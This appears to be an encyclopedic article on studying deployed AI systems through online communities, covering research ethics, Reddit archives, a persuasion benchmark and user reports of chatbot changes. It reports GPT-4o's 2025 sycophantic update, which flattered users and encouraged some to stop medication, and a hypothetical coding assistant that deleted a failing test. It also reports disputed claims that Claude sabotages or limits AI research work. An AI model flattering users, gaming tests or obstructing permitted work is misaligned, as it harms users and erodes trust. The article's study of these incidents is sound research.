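# Online communities as research settings for studying deployed AI systems

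## What online communities offer researchers who study AI

An online community is a group of people who gather in a shared online space with a common purpose and norms. Examples include the members of a subreddit (a topic forum on Reddit), the regulars of a Discord server (a set of chat rooms that its owner can open or close to outsiders), and the volunteers who maintain a piece of open-source software. Many of these people use AI systems, compare notes on them, and argue over whether to allow them in their communities, and some now share their forums with AI systems that post. Researchers who want to know how AI behaves in ordinary use have therefore started to read these communities' discussions, and in some cases to join the communities or experiment on them.

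These researchers study deployed AI systems. A deployed system is an AI model together with its instructions, tools and interface, in use by real people outside a test. A chatbot app, for instance, gives a model instructions that the user does not see, and may add web search or a memory of earlier conversations. The same model can behave quite differently under other instructions, so laboratory results from the model alone apply only partly to the product. Some deployed systems are agents, which use tools to take a series of actions, such as posting, sending email or running code. Much of this research ultimately concerns alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers, users and others affected legitimately want of it.

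*Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment* (Zent, Khadar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a community from the platform that hosts it, since a platform gives people a place to gather but does not by itself produce a shared identity, settled norms or lasting goals. By this standard, OpenAI's Developer Community, a forum where programmers help each other with the company's software interfaces, is a community, but ChatGPT's users as a whole are not, because they share little besides the product. The volunteers of Foldit, a computer game that advances research on protein folding, are also a community, while people who label data for pay on crowdwork sites usually are not, even where the two groups do similar tasks. A pattern that researchers find on a forum of ChatGPT enthusiasts is therefore good evidence about that forum but rather weak evidence about ChatGPT's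 users at large.

### Fast replies and a searchable record

On an active forum, replies, votes and corrections arrive within minutes or hours, whereas a survey has to be designed and sent out first. Threads, edits and rule changes also remain searchable, so researchers can go back to a period that only later turned out to be interesting. The company that runs a chatbot has better data in one respect, because it holds the conversations themselves, but outsiders rarely get access to them. A 1999 workshop report from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internet Research Ethics*, had already noted that researchers could collect data from widely dispersed populations more cheaply and quickly online than in the physical world.

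In a hypothetical thread, a member of a subreddit for programmers writes that she asked an AI coding assistant to fix a failing test and that it deleted the test instead. Her post includes a username, a time, a title, text and perhaps a screenshot of the exchange. A second member replies that the same thing happened to him. A third cannot reproduce it and asks which version she has. Each reply has its own time and a link to the comment it answers, so a researcher can reconstruct who corrected whom. Members also vote the post up or down, producing a public score that roughly measures attention and approval but does not show who voted or why.

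At noon the first member edits her post after finding a line in her own settings file that tells the assistant to remove outdated tests. The site marks the post as edited, though many sites show only the latest wording. In the evening a moderator (someone, usually a volunteer, who sets and enforces a community's rules) removes an abusive reply, leaving a placeholder. A week later the moderators add a rule that every bug report must name the model and its version, and the revision history of the rules page records the date. By then an archiving service has copied the thread. It is also part of the archive, the stored, searchable record of the community's posts, replies, votes and rule changes. A researcher who searches for deleted tests two years later will find the thread there.

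The noon edit is the most useful part of the thread for that researcher. The thread had read as a report of an assistant that cheats, and the edit turned it into a report of one that followed a badly worded instruction. A copy made at ten o'clock would have supported the wrong conclusion and included a witness confirming it. Speed is useful mainly when the researcher also waits for corrections.

### Context, change and scale

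Zent and colleagues argue that online communities have three properties that help with faults in methods that train AI models on people's judgements of the models' outputs. In the best-known of these methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare outputs and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. They argue that such methods often collect judgements only once and away from any real decision, then average them across people who disagree.

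Online communities let researchers study AI in real use. The paper describes a hypothetical AI assistant on Chimp&See, a project whose volunteers identify the species in wildlife images. The assistant predicts the species and marks the parts of the image that led to its prediction. Experienced volunteers can see when it relied on the wrong features and tell the researchers which ones it should have used. The researchers might learn from these corrections that the training images had linked a species to its usual habitat. Paid labellers with no stake in the project have less knowledge to draw on and, according to work the paper cites, are more prone to fatigue and shortcuts.

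Preferences also change, and researchers can observe this in a community. People often revise their idea of a good output after seeing several, which researchers call criteria drift. A single survey cannot distinguish this change from noise in the answers, but a rules page with a version history shows when it happened. In the paper's example, a subreddit's automatic filter suddenly removes far more posts by newcomers. The number of removals alone does not show whether the filter is catching junk or turning away people the forum would like to keep. Members know that one wave of newcomers came from Reddit's front page and is temporary, and that another came from related subreddits and could mean growth.

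The third property is a middle scale, from hundreds of members to hundreds of thousands, at which people can work out conflicts between their values. Averaging the views of people who disagree can produce a rule that suits none of them. Zent and colleagues imagine a mental health forum whose members are split between removing harmful posts and keeping honest accounts of illness. After discussion, the members settle on "warn, don't remove" for posts about past struggles and immediate removal for posts that encourage harm now. Averaging members' strictness scores would not have produced that distinction between past and present. When members do not agree, communities fall back on votes or a moderator's discretion.

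All three illustrations are hypothetical, and the position paper supports its claims with earlier research on communities rather than a trial of its own. Zent and colleagues acknowledge that discussion amplifies organisers and frequent posters over members who only read, and that an open forum invites bad actors who may corrupt the data. They also propose that communities become partners in research. The three properties mostly concern what members want from an AI system, which limits their use for studying deployed systems. To learn what a system did, a researcher still depends on what members chose to post about it.

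### Five gaps in the record

Any record of this kind has gaps, and five of them recur.

1. Who posts. *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), a study of workers under surveillance, describes most Reddit users as young, white, male, middle-class, college-educated and based in the United States. Individual posters are harder still to place. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, had to infer from the posts who was a teenager.
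2. How many people had the experience and stayed silent. The reporting rate is the share of people who meet a behaviour and then post about it. If 200 people report a fault and one in ten of those affected posts, the fault reached 2,000 people; if one in a thousand posts, it reached 200,000. The rate itself can jump when a thread becomes popular, and then reports rise although the fault has not spread.
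3. Which model and instructions were running. A company can change the model behind an unchanged product name, and users add instructions of their own, as in the imagined thread. A post that names only the product leaves both open.
4. What members or moderators deleted. The answer depends on how the researcher obtained the data. *Characterizing English Variation across Social Media Communities with BERT*, a language study from 2021, used an archive in which posts survive even if their writers delete them after collection. *Towards Expectation Detection in Language* (2026) fetched an older collection afresh from Reddit and left out whatever users had deleted since. Two teams can therefore study the same forum and hold different records of it.
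5. Which accounts are human. UKRI's *Internet-mediated research*, guidance from the British public research funder, lists the difficulty of establishing a participant's real identity among the dilemmas of online work. Now that agents can post, a reply that confirms a fault may come from a program.

How much missing information matters depends on the claim. A single thread can show that a system is capable of some behaviour if it includes the full exchange and a second member reproduces it, even when the reporting rate is unknown. Estimating how common the behaviour is requires the reporting rate. Claiming that a new model caused the behaviour requires knowing which model was running before and after it appeared.

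### Reading, watching and intervening

Researchers can involve themselves in a community to different degrees. Reading an archive involves them least. It lets them cover years of posts after the fact without changing anything members see, but they cannot ask the programmer in the imagined thread to open her settings file.

A researcher who watches an online community live can save a post before its writer deletes it and note which version of a product is available that day. This is still an observational study, which records what happens without changing it, as long as the researcher stays silent and members don't behave differently because they know someone is watching. Like archive work, live observation provides weak evidence about causes. If complaints follow a software update, the update may have caused them, or a news story from the same morning may have.

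An intervention is an action by the researcher that changes what community members see or experience, such as posting a comment or deploying an AI agent in a forum. The most informative form is the field experiment, in which the researcher assigns interventions at random in an everyday setting. If threads are randomly assigned to receive an AI-written reply or not, a difference in outcome larger than chance would produce is evidence that the replies caused it. Because members are doing what they would have done anyway, field experiments can also have high ecological validity, meaning that the study's conditions are close to those to which its conclusions are applied. However, these experiments may expose people who came to talk about something else to a risk they never accepted.

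American research rules distinguish observing people from having contact with them. In the definitions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, interaction includes any communication between investigator and subject, and intervention includes manipulating the subject's environment for research purposes. A silent observer who sends a poster one question has therefore interacted with a subject. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) singles out studies that expose people or systems to the harm being studied. Its examples include a covert experiment with AI-written comments on the debating forum r/ChangeMyView, and a study in which researchers submitted flawed code to the Linux project without telling its maintainers.

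### Consent, review and debriefing

Informed consent is agreement to take part, given beforehand by someone who knows what the study involves. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires researchers to tell people that the study is research, what it is for, how long it will last and what will happen in it. They must also describe the foreseeable risks and benefits, explain how far the records will stay confidential, give a contact for questions, and make clear that anyone may refuse, or stop at any time, without penalty. Clicking "accept" on a website's terms of service involves none of these disclosures, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the two kinds of agreement as distinct.

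In an ethics review, an independent committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, reviews the research plan. According to Sen and colleagues, the committee usually checks before recruitment begins that the risks are as low as possible and reasonable given the benefits, and that ordinary people can understand the consent materials. They add that not every country or discipline has such committees.

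Much research on communities never comes under full review because of how the American rules define a human subject. A human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains or uses. Information about behaviour is private if the person can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording it. Reading public posts without interacting with the people who wrote them usually meets neither part of the definition. *r/ADHD* (2026), a study of posts about time management on a subreddit for people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, took this view of its own data, and the review of the study of teenagers and chatbots reached the same result.

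Review boards disagree more than these cases suggest. In a 2019 study reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Zimmer and Chapman presented boards at 77 American institutions with a plan to scrape public comments, with usernames, from newspaper sites whose terms forbid it. Of the respondents, 28% thought their board would not regard this as human-subjects research, 18% expected an exemption, 21% a faster form of review and 33% a review by the full board. Only a quarter felt prepared to judge research on large datasets. Whether a study is ruled exempt therefore depends partly on where the researchers work.

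Where the rules do apply, a board can still waive consent. The Code of Federal Regulations sets these conditions:

- the research carries no more than minimal risk;
- the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver;
- if it uses identifiable private information, they could not practicably do it without the identifying details;
- the waiver will not harm the subjects' rights and welfare;
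- whenever appropriate, subjects receive further information afterwards.

The last condition leads to debriefing, telling participants after a study what was done and why. Athabasca University's *Principle H* quotes a textbook definition that adds a second purpose, removing harmful effects of deception. Debriefing does not make every deception acceptable. The University of Pittsburgh tells its researchers that the federal rules do not provide for deception in studies that pose more than minimal risk. Sen and colleagues also note the practical limits of debriefing in large or anonymous studies. Online, a researcher can message an account, but its owner may have abandoned it, and people who read a thread without replying leave no way to contact them.

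### Public posts and members' expectations

The usual defence of studying an open forum without consent is that it resembles a public park, where anyone may watch passers-by. Offline, the professional code for psychologists in Defiance College's *Institutional Review Board Materials* similarly lets them record people in public places without consent, provided the research is purely naturalistic observation and they do not expect the recording to identify or harm anyone. *Patterns of Routes of Administration and Drug Tampering for Nonmedical Opioid Consumption* (2021) applies the argument to Reddit. It concludes that users were fully aware that anyone could read their posts, because the subreddits it studied had no password and thousands of subscribers.

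That conclusion is an inference from how the site works, and research that asked people directly suggests otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hudson and Bruckman found in 2005 that people in public chatrooms expected more privacy than the rooms offered. In *Automating dynamic consent decisions for the processing of social media data* (2019), participants judged a third of the publicly available data unsuitable for sharing with researchers. This is a share of the data, not of users who object to research. The same person may be willing to share one public post but not another, and a forum's privacy setting cannot capture that difference. Some scholars therefore think privacy depends on context. A post about an illness, written for fellow patients, can do harm when someone moves it elsewhere, even though it was never secret.

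Researchers can seldom ask every member of an online community for consent. *Understanding who uses Reddit* (2021), which profiled users who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, says that seeking consent afterwards from hundreds or thousands of people is often infeasible, and follows guidelines that allow consent to be waived if researchers protect anonymity. This is a sound reason for not seeking consent, but it doesn't show whether members would have given it. UKRI advises researchers to examine critically whether a communication is really public, and notes that some users, including children, may not understand the implications of posting.

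Anonymity also protects only individuals. *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* (2025), a study of job seekers' posts that qualified for exemption from review, argues that researchers should also weigh harms to the community. Members of a support forum may write less openly once they learn that researchers read it, even if no paper identifies them.

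## Reddit archives: research without contact with members

Researchers who study AI have used Reddit's archives in two ways. One team read three years of posts to find out how people who make art talk about AI tools. OpenAI used threads from the debating forum r/ChangeMyView to test its models.

### What artists said about AI tools, 2022 to 2025

In *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied how people pick up AI literacy without being taught. AI literacy is the knowledge and skill needed to use AI tools and judge their output. They drew on 80 subreddits, some for traditional art and some for particular tools such as the image generator Midjourney. Each of the several steps from the raw archive to the findings could lose or distort information.

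The posts came from Reddit for Researchers, the platform's official access programme, and ran from April 2022 to February 2025. The archive ended there, more than a year before the paper appeared, so the findings describe people working with the tools of that time. To choose forums, the team started from earlier research and online lists of art subreddits. They searched each forum for "AI" and dropped it if none of the top five results discussed AI meaningfully. This sensible filter removes forums whose members ignore AI, so the study cannot show how common such indifference is.

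A keyword search then returned 129,016 posts and about 1.6 million comments. The keywords covered tool names, general terms such as "AI", and techniques for making images. The search may miss relevant posts that use none of these terms, such as a picture posted with a question about why "it" always ruins the hands.

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, a study of conflict over AI in 25 subreddits, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a keyword search can miss. They had considered selecting posts by terms such as "AI slop" and "luddite", but a strict version of that search kept only 113 of 382 posts sampled from forums that support, oppose or debate AI, and a looser version kept 156. Members often relied on an image, a meme or the forum's name to make their point, so Zhang and colleagues dropped the keywords and kept every post. The search by Liu and colleagues included the bare word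 "AI" and probably missed a smaller share, but it will also have missed posts that rely on pictures, which is a weakness in a study of artists.

Removing posts that were not in English or had five words or fewer left 122,506 conversations. The team ran a topic model, an algorithm that groups words that tend to occur together, on these conversations and merged the usable topics into six themes. They then read the original post and up to five of its highest-scoring comments in 900 conversations, 150 from each theme. Those comments could easily exclude a correction posted after most people had voted.

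Of the 900 conversations, 810 were about AI. The largest group, 46.0%, concerned getting tools to work, and about three-quarters of that group were requests for help. Another 15.4% discussed what AI can and cannot do, 11.5% discussed ethics, and 9.9% shared resources or asked for feedback on work. These percentages describe the sample better than the forums, because each theme supplied 150 conversations regardless of its size. For example, complaints about tools made up 26.2% of all posts, while tips on writing prompts made up 6.7%.

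The team used Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model from Anthropic, to label the whole archive. It marked 9,771 conversations, such as offers of paid commissions, as unrelated to AI, and removing them left 112,735. The model agreed with the human labels 81% of the time on a test set of 300. If that rate held across the archive, about 23,000 conversations would be mislabeled, more than twice the number removed.

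The labels also depended on comments from bots. Some subreddits run a bot that replies to AI images with a request for the prompt, and without such comments the model's accuracy fell to 56%. Its accuracy may therefore differ between forums with and without a bot, or change when a forum introduces one. A researcher could mistake either effect for a difference in what people discuss.

For the analysis over time, Liu and colleagues compared the month before a major event with the months after it. Some of their largest shifts were these:

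| Event | Kind of conversation | Month before | Month after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | What AI can and cannot do | 17 | 285 |
| ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | Ethics | 70 | 276 |
| Reddit's pricing dispute, spring 2023 | Getting tools to work | 3,148 | 2,052 |
| Reddit's pricing dispute, spring 2023 | Ethics | 411 | 196 |
| Image generator DALL·E 3 added to ChatGPT, October 2023 | Sharing and feedback | 161 | 358 |

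Practical questions made up roughly 55 to 60% of conversations throughout, while discussion of ethics and the limits of AI rose around well-publicised events. The practical share averaged 59.3% in forums about tools and 43.2% in general creative forums, so including the tool forums only partly explains the practical emphasis. Liu and colleagues conclude that courses which begin with how AI works may be starting in the wrong place for these users.

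The timing is harder to interpret. The pricing dispute began when Reddit started charging heavily for access to its data, which pushed popular third-party apps to close and set off protests across the site. The number of conversations about getting tools to work fell by a third, although the dispute had nothing to do with how well the tools worked. Their share of all conversations rose by 1.6 percentage points over the same months because other subjects fell further, so the direction of the trend depends on whether a chart shows counts or shares.

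The increase from 17 to 285 also starts from a very small base. The 80 forums include r/ChatGPT, which is very unlikely to have contributed posts about ChatGPT before its release, so some of the growth may come from a new forum entering the data. Lensa AI, an app that turns selfies into portraits, was also going viral at about this time and adding to arguments about originality. Liu and colleagues therefore avoid strong causal claims.

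The archive contains some evidence about how the systems behaved. In the sample, 46 conversations documented limitations, and such posts often included prompts, partial transcripts or screenshots that a researcher could try to reproduce. Researchers cannot estimate a failure rate from these posts, because help-seeking posts come from people who are stuck and, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, experienced creators tend to post less. The small share of posts on ethics is also weak evidence that artists care little about ethics, since someone with a settled objection to AI has no technical problem to ask about.

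### Stored debates as material for testing models

On r/ChangeMyView, members post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a delta. The archive therefore records which arguments posters said had changed their views, which makes it unusually attractive for research on persuasion.

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), a safety report published with a new model, describes a persuasion test built from these threads. OpenAI collected existing posts and persuasive human replies to them, then had its models write replies to the posts. In one sample post, the writer argues that guests should take off their shoes by default because shoes carry dirt. Human evaluators saw a post with one reply, written by either a person or a model, and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI compared the scores from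 3,000 such evaluations. It posted nothing on the forum, unlike the researchers who later ran a live experiment there.

The result is the probability that a randomly chosen model reply receives a higher grade than a randomly chosen human reply:

score = P(grade of model reply > grade of human reply)

OpenAI reads this roughly as a percentile, so a score of 85% puts the model at the 85th percentile of human replies. The grades are coarse, however, so replies can tie, and the way ties are counted affects the score. If the model's reply wins 40% of comparisons, ties in 30% and loses 30%, the formula gives 40%, which looks worse than human, but counting each tie as half a win gives 55%. OpenAI does not specify in its description how it handled ties or whether the "persuasive" human replies had all earned deltas. Beating replies that had earned deltas would be a greater achievement than beating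 ordinary comments.

In December 2024, GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1-mini and o1 all scored between about 80 and 90%. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, from January 2025, put o3-mini in the same range. The company set its threshold for clearly superhuman persuasion above the 95th percentile and reported that no model had reached it. Newer models have since replaced all five. OpenAI used the test that winter, but it is unclear whether it still does.

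A high grade from an evaluator does not show that a reply changed anyone's mind. The evaluators had not written the posts and need not have held the opinions in them. They judged how persuasive a reply looked. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) includes a similar test for language models, in which a model reads a forum post and a reply as an outside observer and predicts whether the poster awarded a delta. For a human reply, the archive can show whether the poster did. The replies that OpenAI's models wrote cannot be checked this way, because the posters never saw them.

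OpenAI had itself measured persuasion more directly, by testing how far GPT-4o's articles and chatbots shifted participants' opinions on political topics (*GPT-4o System Card*, 2024). Overall they were no more persuasive than articles by professional writers, though they did better in three of twelve cases. In a related test of the model's voice, with more than 3,800 participants, AI conversations shifted opinion 65% as much as conversations with a human. These results suggest that GPT-4o's high score on r/ChangeMyView is a poor guide to how much a model would change people's beliefs. They don't contradict that score, because the topics and the people GPT-4o was compared with differed, and the version of the model may have differed too.

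The r/ChangeMyView test also fell short of studying a deployed system. OpenAI graded single replies that its models wrote on request, and the o3-mini it tested was a near-final version. The forum supplied realistic disagreements and a human baseline, but the models' training data may have included the same public threads, along with the arguments that won. Liu and colleagues studied posts by people who were using deployed tools, but had no control over which tool or prompt lay behind a post. Neither project observed how a model's words affected a member of the forum, which would require a record of what members read and what they thought before and afterwards.

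### Access after Pushshift

For years, researchers could get old Reddit posts from Pushshift, a free public archive. Baker and Kadiyala (2026) report in *A System for Dynamically Tracking Content Moderation on Reddit* that it closed to the public in 2023 after a dispute with Reddit over the terms for using its data. It later reopened to moderators only, giving each access to their own community's posts. Reddit also prohibits anyone from distributing deleted content. Baker and Kadiyala think these changes effectively made studies built on Pushshift impossible to reproduce.

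Archive research has continued nonetheless. Zhang and colleagues combined Pushshift with Arctic Shift, a separate archive of Reddit posts, and collected everything in their 25 subreddits up to June 2026. Liu and colleagues used Reddit's official programme. Reddit decides who gets access through that programme, so a second team wanting to check the study of artists would need Reddit to admit it and supply the same posts. An unofficial archive requires no application, but its users depend on a service that could face the same objections as Pushshift.

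Baker and Kadiyala propose that researchers make their own records as posts appear. Their software saves new posts from chosen users or communities, then checks them at regular intervals for changes in scores and action by moderators. In a three-day trial that followed 1,807 users, the daily checks were off schedule by 34 seconds on average. Reddit allows only 1,000 requests every ten minutes, so researchers must choose between following more people and checking them more often. A larger drawback is that recording starts only when someone switches it on, so a researcher who starts in October, after hearing that a chatbot changed in August, will have no record of July. The Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages, can fill some gaps, but Baker and Kadiyala note that even popular subreddits may go months or more than a year between copies.

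Deleted posts are a problem even for a team with full access. Zhang and colleagues dropped every post whose author or text the archive marked as removed or deleted. This excluded about 8% of posts in forums devoted to the conflict over AI and 31% in general AI forums such as r/ChatGPT. In the study's main comparison, 30.0% of posts in the conflict forums were toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people away, against 4.4% in the general forums. If moderators of the general forums had been removing toxic posts more actively, part of that gap would reflect moderation rather than members' behaviour.

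The effect would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. Even if half of the missing posts in the general forums had been toxic, the rate there would have been about 26%, still below 30.0%. Zhang and colleagues call the gap descriptive because the two groups differ in size, topic and period as well as in moderation. The direction of the difference looks fairly secure, but "more than six times as toxic" describes only the posts that survived.

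Deleting a post is the closest its writer can come to withdrawing from a study they have never heard of. But removed posts are the ones that researchers who study moderation most need. Baker and Kadiyala's software saves a post before anyone can remove it. The software does not automatically publish what it collects, and its licence forbids commercial use, but Baker and Kadiyala acknowledge that others could misuse it. A ban on sharing deleted posts keeps them out of public datasets but does not erase researchers' own copies.

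### Why a quotation can identify its author

Suppose a paper quoted a sentence from the imagined programmer whose AI assistant deleted a test, word for word, but left out her username. A reader could still paste the sentence into a search engine, find the thread and see her username there. Her profile might then lead to public posts in other forums about her city, her employer or an illness. Even if she used a pseudonym in all of them, together they could be enough to identify her.

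Zhang and colleagues took more care, with reason, since their material includes insults, and people on each side of the conflict report harassment by the other. Their ethics board approved the study, and they had no contact with users. They reasoned that people may still expect privacy in posts that anyone can read. They paraphrased all their examples from Reddit and left out usernames, web addresses and the subreddit each example came from. They used author identifiers only to calculate figures for groups. Linking each person's posts let them report, without singling anyone out, that people who posted about actions against AI, such as altering images to disrupt training, were less likely to post toxic content than others in the same subreddit.

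These precautions reduce the risk but do not remove it. Liu and colleagues describe their paraphrasing as light, and a light rewording may preserve an unusual combination of tool, task and mishap. Search engines that match meaning as well as exact words make such details easier to trace. Small totals can also narrow a search. Zhang and colleagues report that twelve posts about harassment or pressure in forums that support AI all came from one subreddit, which they name, so a determined reader with an archive would know which subreddit to search.

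Paraphrasing posts also makes the research harder to check. A single word can determine whether a post is toxic, so readers who see only a paraphrase cannot judge for themselves and must rely on the team's account of how it labelled the originals. Zhang and colleagues report that three people labelled 766 posts independently before comparing results. On the more heated forums, their agreement reached 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Readers can use this figure to judge how consistent the labels were without the posts being published.

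Reddit's approval gave Liu and colleagues access to the posts, but the members had not agreed to take part. During the 2023 protests, some had complained in posts that Reddit was selling their comments to Google to train AI. Objecting to training is not the same as objecting to academic research, though a member might reasonably dislike both. OpenAI's published procedure for r/ChangeMyView likewise includes no step for asking members or moderators for consent, even though OpenAI turned members' arguments into a benchmark for a commercial product.

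Paraphrasing also happens only after a model has processed the original text. Claude had processed the conversations as written before Liu and colleagues reworded any quotations. Zhang and colleagues ran another commercial model, GPT-5.4-mini, over the titles and text of some 335,000 posts. Readers of the two papers see disguised examples, but whoever hosted those models received the original wording.

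## User reports of changed chatbot behaviour

People who use a chatbot every day often post that it has changed, saying that it flatters them more, forgets what they told it, or writes worse code than it did a month earlier. A single post is weak evidence, because the writer may have set a harder task or received a worse answer by chance. In several cases from 2025 and 2026, however, the company that ran the chatbot investigated and published its findings, so outsiders can compare them with the users' reports.

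### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users even when it should have disagreed with them. It validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. It had expected a subtle change and did not announce it. It monitored usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it could see a problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that accompany each conversation, to limit the damage. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April, according to a thread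 of the same name on its developer forum, and its longer account on 2 May.

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, describe posts in which ChatGPT encouraged people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. They place the update in the third week of April and the rollback about a week later. OpenAI gives no date for the first complaint, but by its dates the rollback began only four days after the release began.

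Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of prompts, had looked good. The small group of users who received the new version in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the pre-release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI decided to release the new version based on the users' response, and later called that decision wrong.

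The A/B test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy. In training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this helped weaken the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to win approval would tend to do well on it. A written complaint can explain what is wrong with an answer that other users liked.

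OpenAI tentatively attributes the model's increased flattery to the combined effect of several changes that each looked beneficial alone. It also thinks that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse. It reported no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

It is also unclear how much public complaints drove the rollback. Dai and colleagues conjecture that likes and reposts on Twitter gave a rough count, showing that many people had encountered the same behaviour and agreed that it was a problem. OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up, but did not separate the influence of public posts from that of ratings and internal signals.

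### Complaints about Claude in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has published two investigations of this kind into its Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) deals with complaints from August and September 2025. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from 23 April 2026, deals with complaints that began in early March and mostly concerned Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code. Between them they describe six problems:

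| Problem | Began | Ended | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting of requests to servers configured for very long inputs | 5 August 2025 | 4–18 September 2025 | Sonnet 4 |
| Stray characters and syntax errors from misconfigured servers | 25 August 2025 | 28 August–2 September 2025 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
| Compiler bug that sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | 25–26 August 2025 | 4–12 September 2025 | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |
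| Lower default setting for reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Repeated deletion of the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

In 2025 Anthropic confirmed that users had encountered real faults, but it expanded its account over several weeks. In an early notice, which the blogger Willison reproduces, it acknowledged 56.5 hours of degraded answers from Opus 4.1 and said the same issue had affected Opus 4. On 9 September it listed two further bugs in Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). Three days later it added Opus 3 after noticing user reports that were consistent with one of the bugs. A researcher who treated the first notice as complete would have dismissed accurate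 complaints about Sonnet 4.

Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load, and attributed the reported problems to infrastructure bugs alone. Its evidence supports a slightly narrower claim. When complaints began in early August, the only known bug was misrouting about 0.8% of requests made to one model, and Anthropic found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation, so some of the people complaining then had probably not encountered a bug. Anthropic also could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, and only suspects that it affected that model.

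Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, describes an unusually detailed complaint from 2026, an analysis on the code-hosting site GitHub, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. According to the analysis, between late February and early March Claude Code began to edit files after reading less of the surrounding code, made more mistakes and needed more correction. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* adds that Laurenzo found a strong correlation between the decline and a feature that hid the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied in a comment reposted under the name bcherny that the feature changed only the display, not the reasoning itself.

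Laurenzo and Cherny may both have been right. Anthropic later confirmed that Claude Code had got worse, for reasons unrelated to the display. But the earliest change it identified dates from 4 March, so it cannot explain the decline Laurenzo found beginning in late February. Cherny had mentioned another possible cause, a feature from early February that lets the model decide how much to reason, but Anthropic did not list it among the causes, so the start of the decline has no confirmed explanation.

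Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had weakened Claude to use less of it. Anthropic replied that it never intentionally degrades its models. However, it had deliberately lowered the default effort setting to spare users long waits and heavy token use, and its own tests had shown that this made Claude slightly less capable. The users were right that a deliberate choice had made the product worse, but their theory about the motive remains unproven.

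All three problems of 2026 were in the products around the model. The API, which programmers use to send requests directly to the model, worked normally. An outsider who tested Opus 4.6 through the API in March would have found nothing wrong and might have concluded that users were imagining the problems.

*One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) describes a November 2026 dispute over whether Claude sabotages machine-learning research. Pietro Schirano, who says he once worked for Anthropic as a contractor, claimed that Claude tries to do so at every stage. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company degrades answers about AI research at serving time, when the model responds to a user, but said it had limited some of these skills in training a recent model, Fable 5.2. Users who ran into those limits could therefore have noticed a real and intended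 weakness. This does not establish sabotage, which would require the model to work against the user while appearing to help.

### Advice to go to sleep

In May 2026, users complained that Claude was telling them to go to sleep. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, found hundreds of Reddit users who had described this in posts going back months. Claude sometimes repeated the advice several times in one conversation, and one user usually received it at about 8:30 in the morning. Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, acknowledged the habit on 11 May (Exame, *O Claude manda você dormir*, 2026). He called it a "character tic" that the company hoped to fix in future models. According to IBM's *Why is Claude telling you to go to sleep?* (2026), he said that Claude had also told him, during the day, to go to sleep.

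The behaviour exists, but nobody has confirmed its cause. Some users thought Anthropic had trained Claude to protect their wellbeing, and others thought the company wanted to save computing power. Quiroz-Gutierrez considers both explanations unlikely, partly because Claude has no information about how much a person has been using it. Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, suggested that Claude was repeating a phrase common in its training data. Leo Derikiants, who runs a small AI laboratory, suggested that the cause might be a hidden instruction, or conversations approaching the limit of how much text the model can handle at once.

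Derikiants's last idea would be fairly easy to test. If long conversations prompt the advice, Claude should give it more often when a researcher pads the same conversation with extra text. Forum posts cannot show whether the idea is right, because people who talk to Claude for hours may also be more likely to do so at night and to post about it afterwards.

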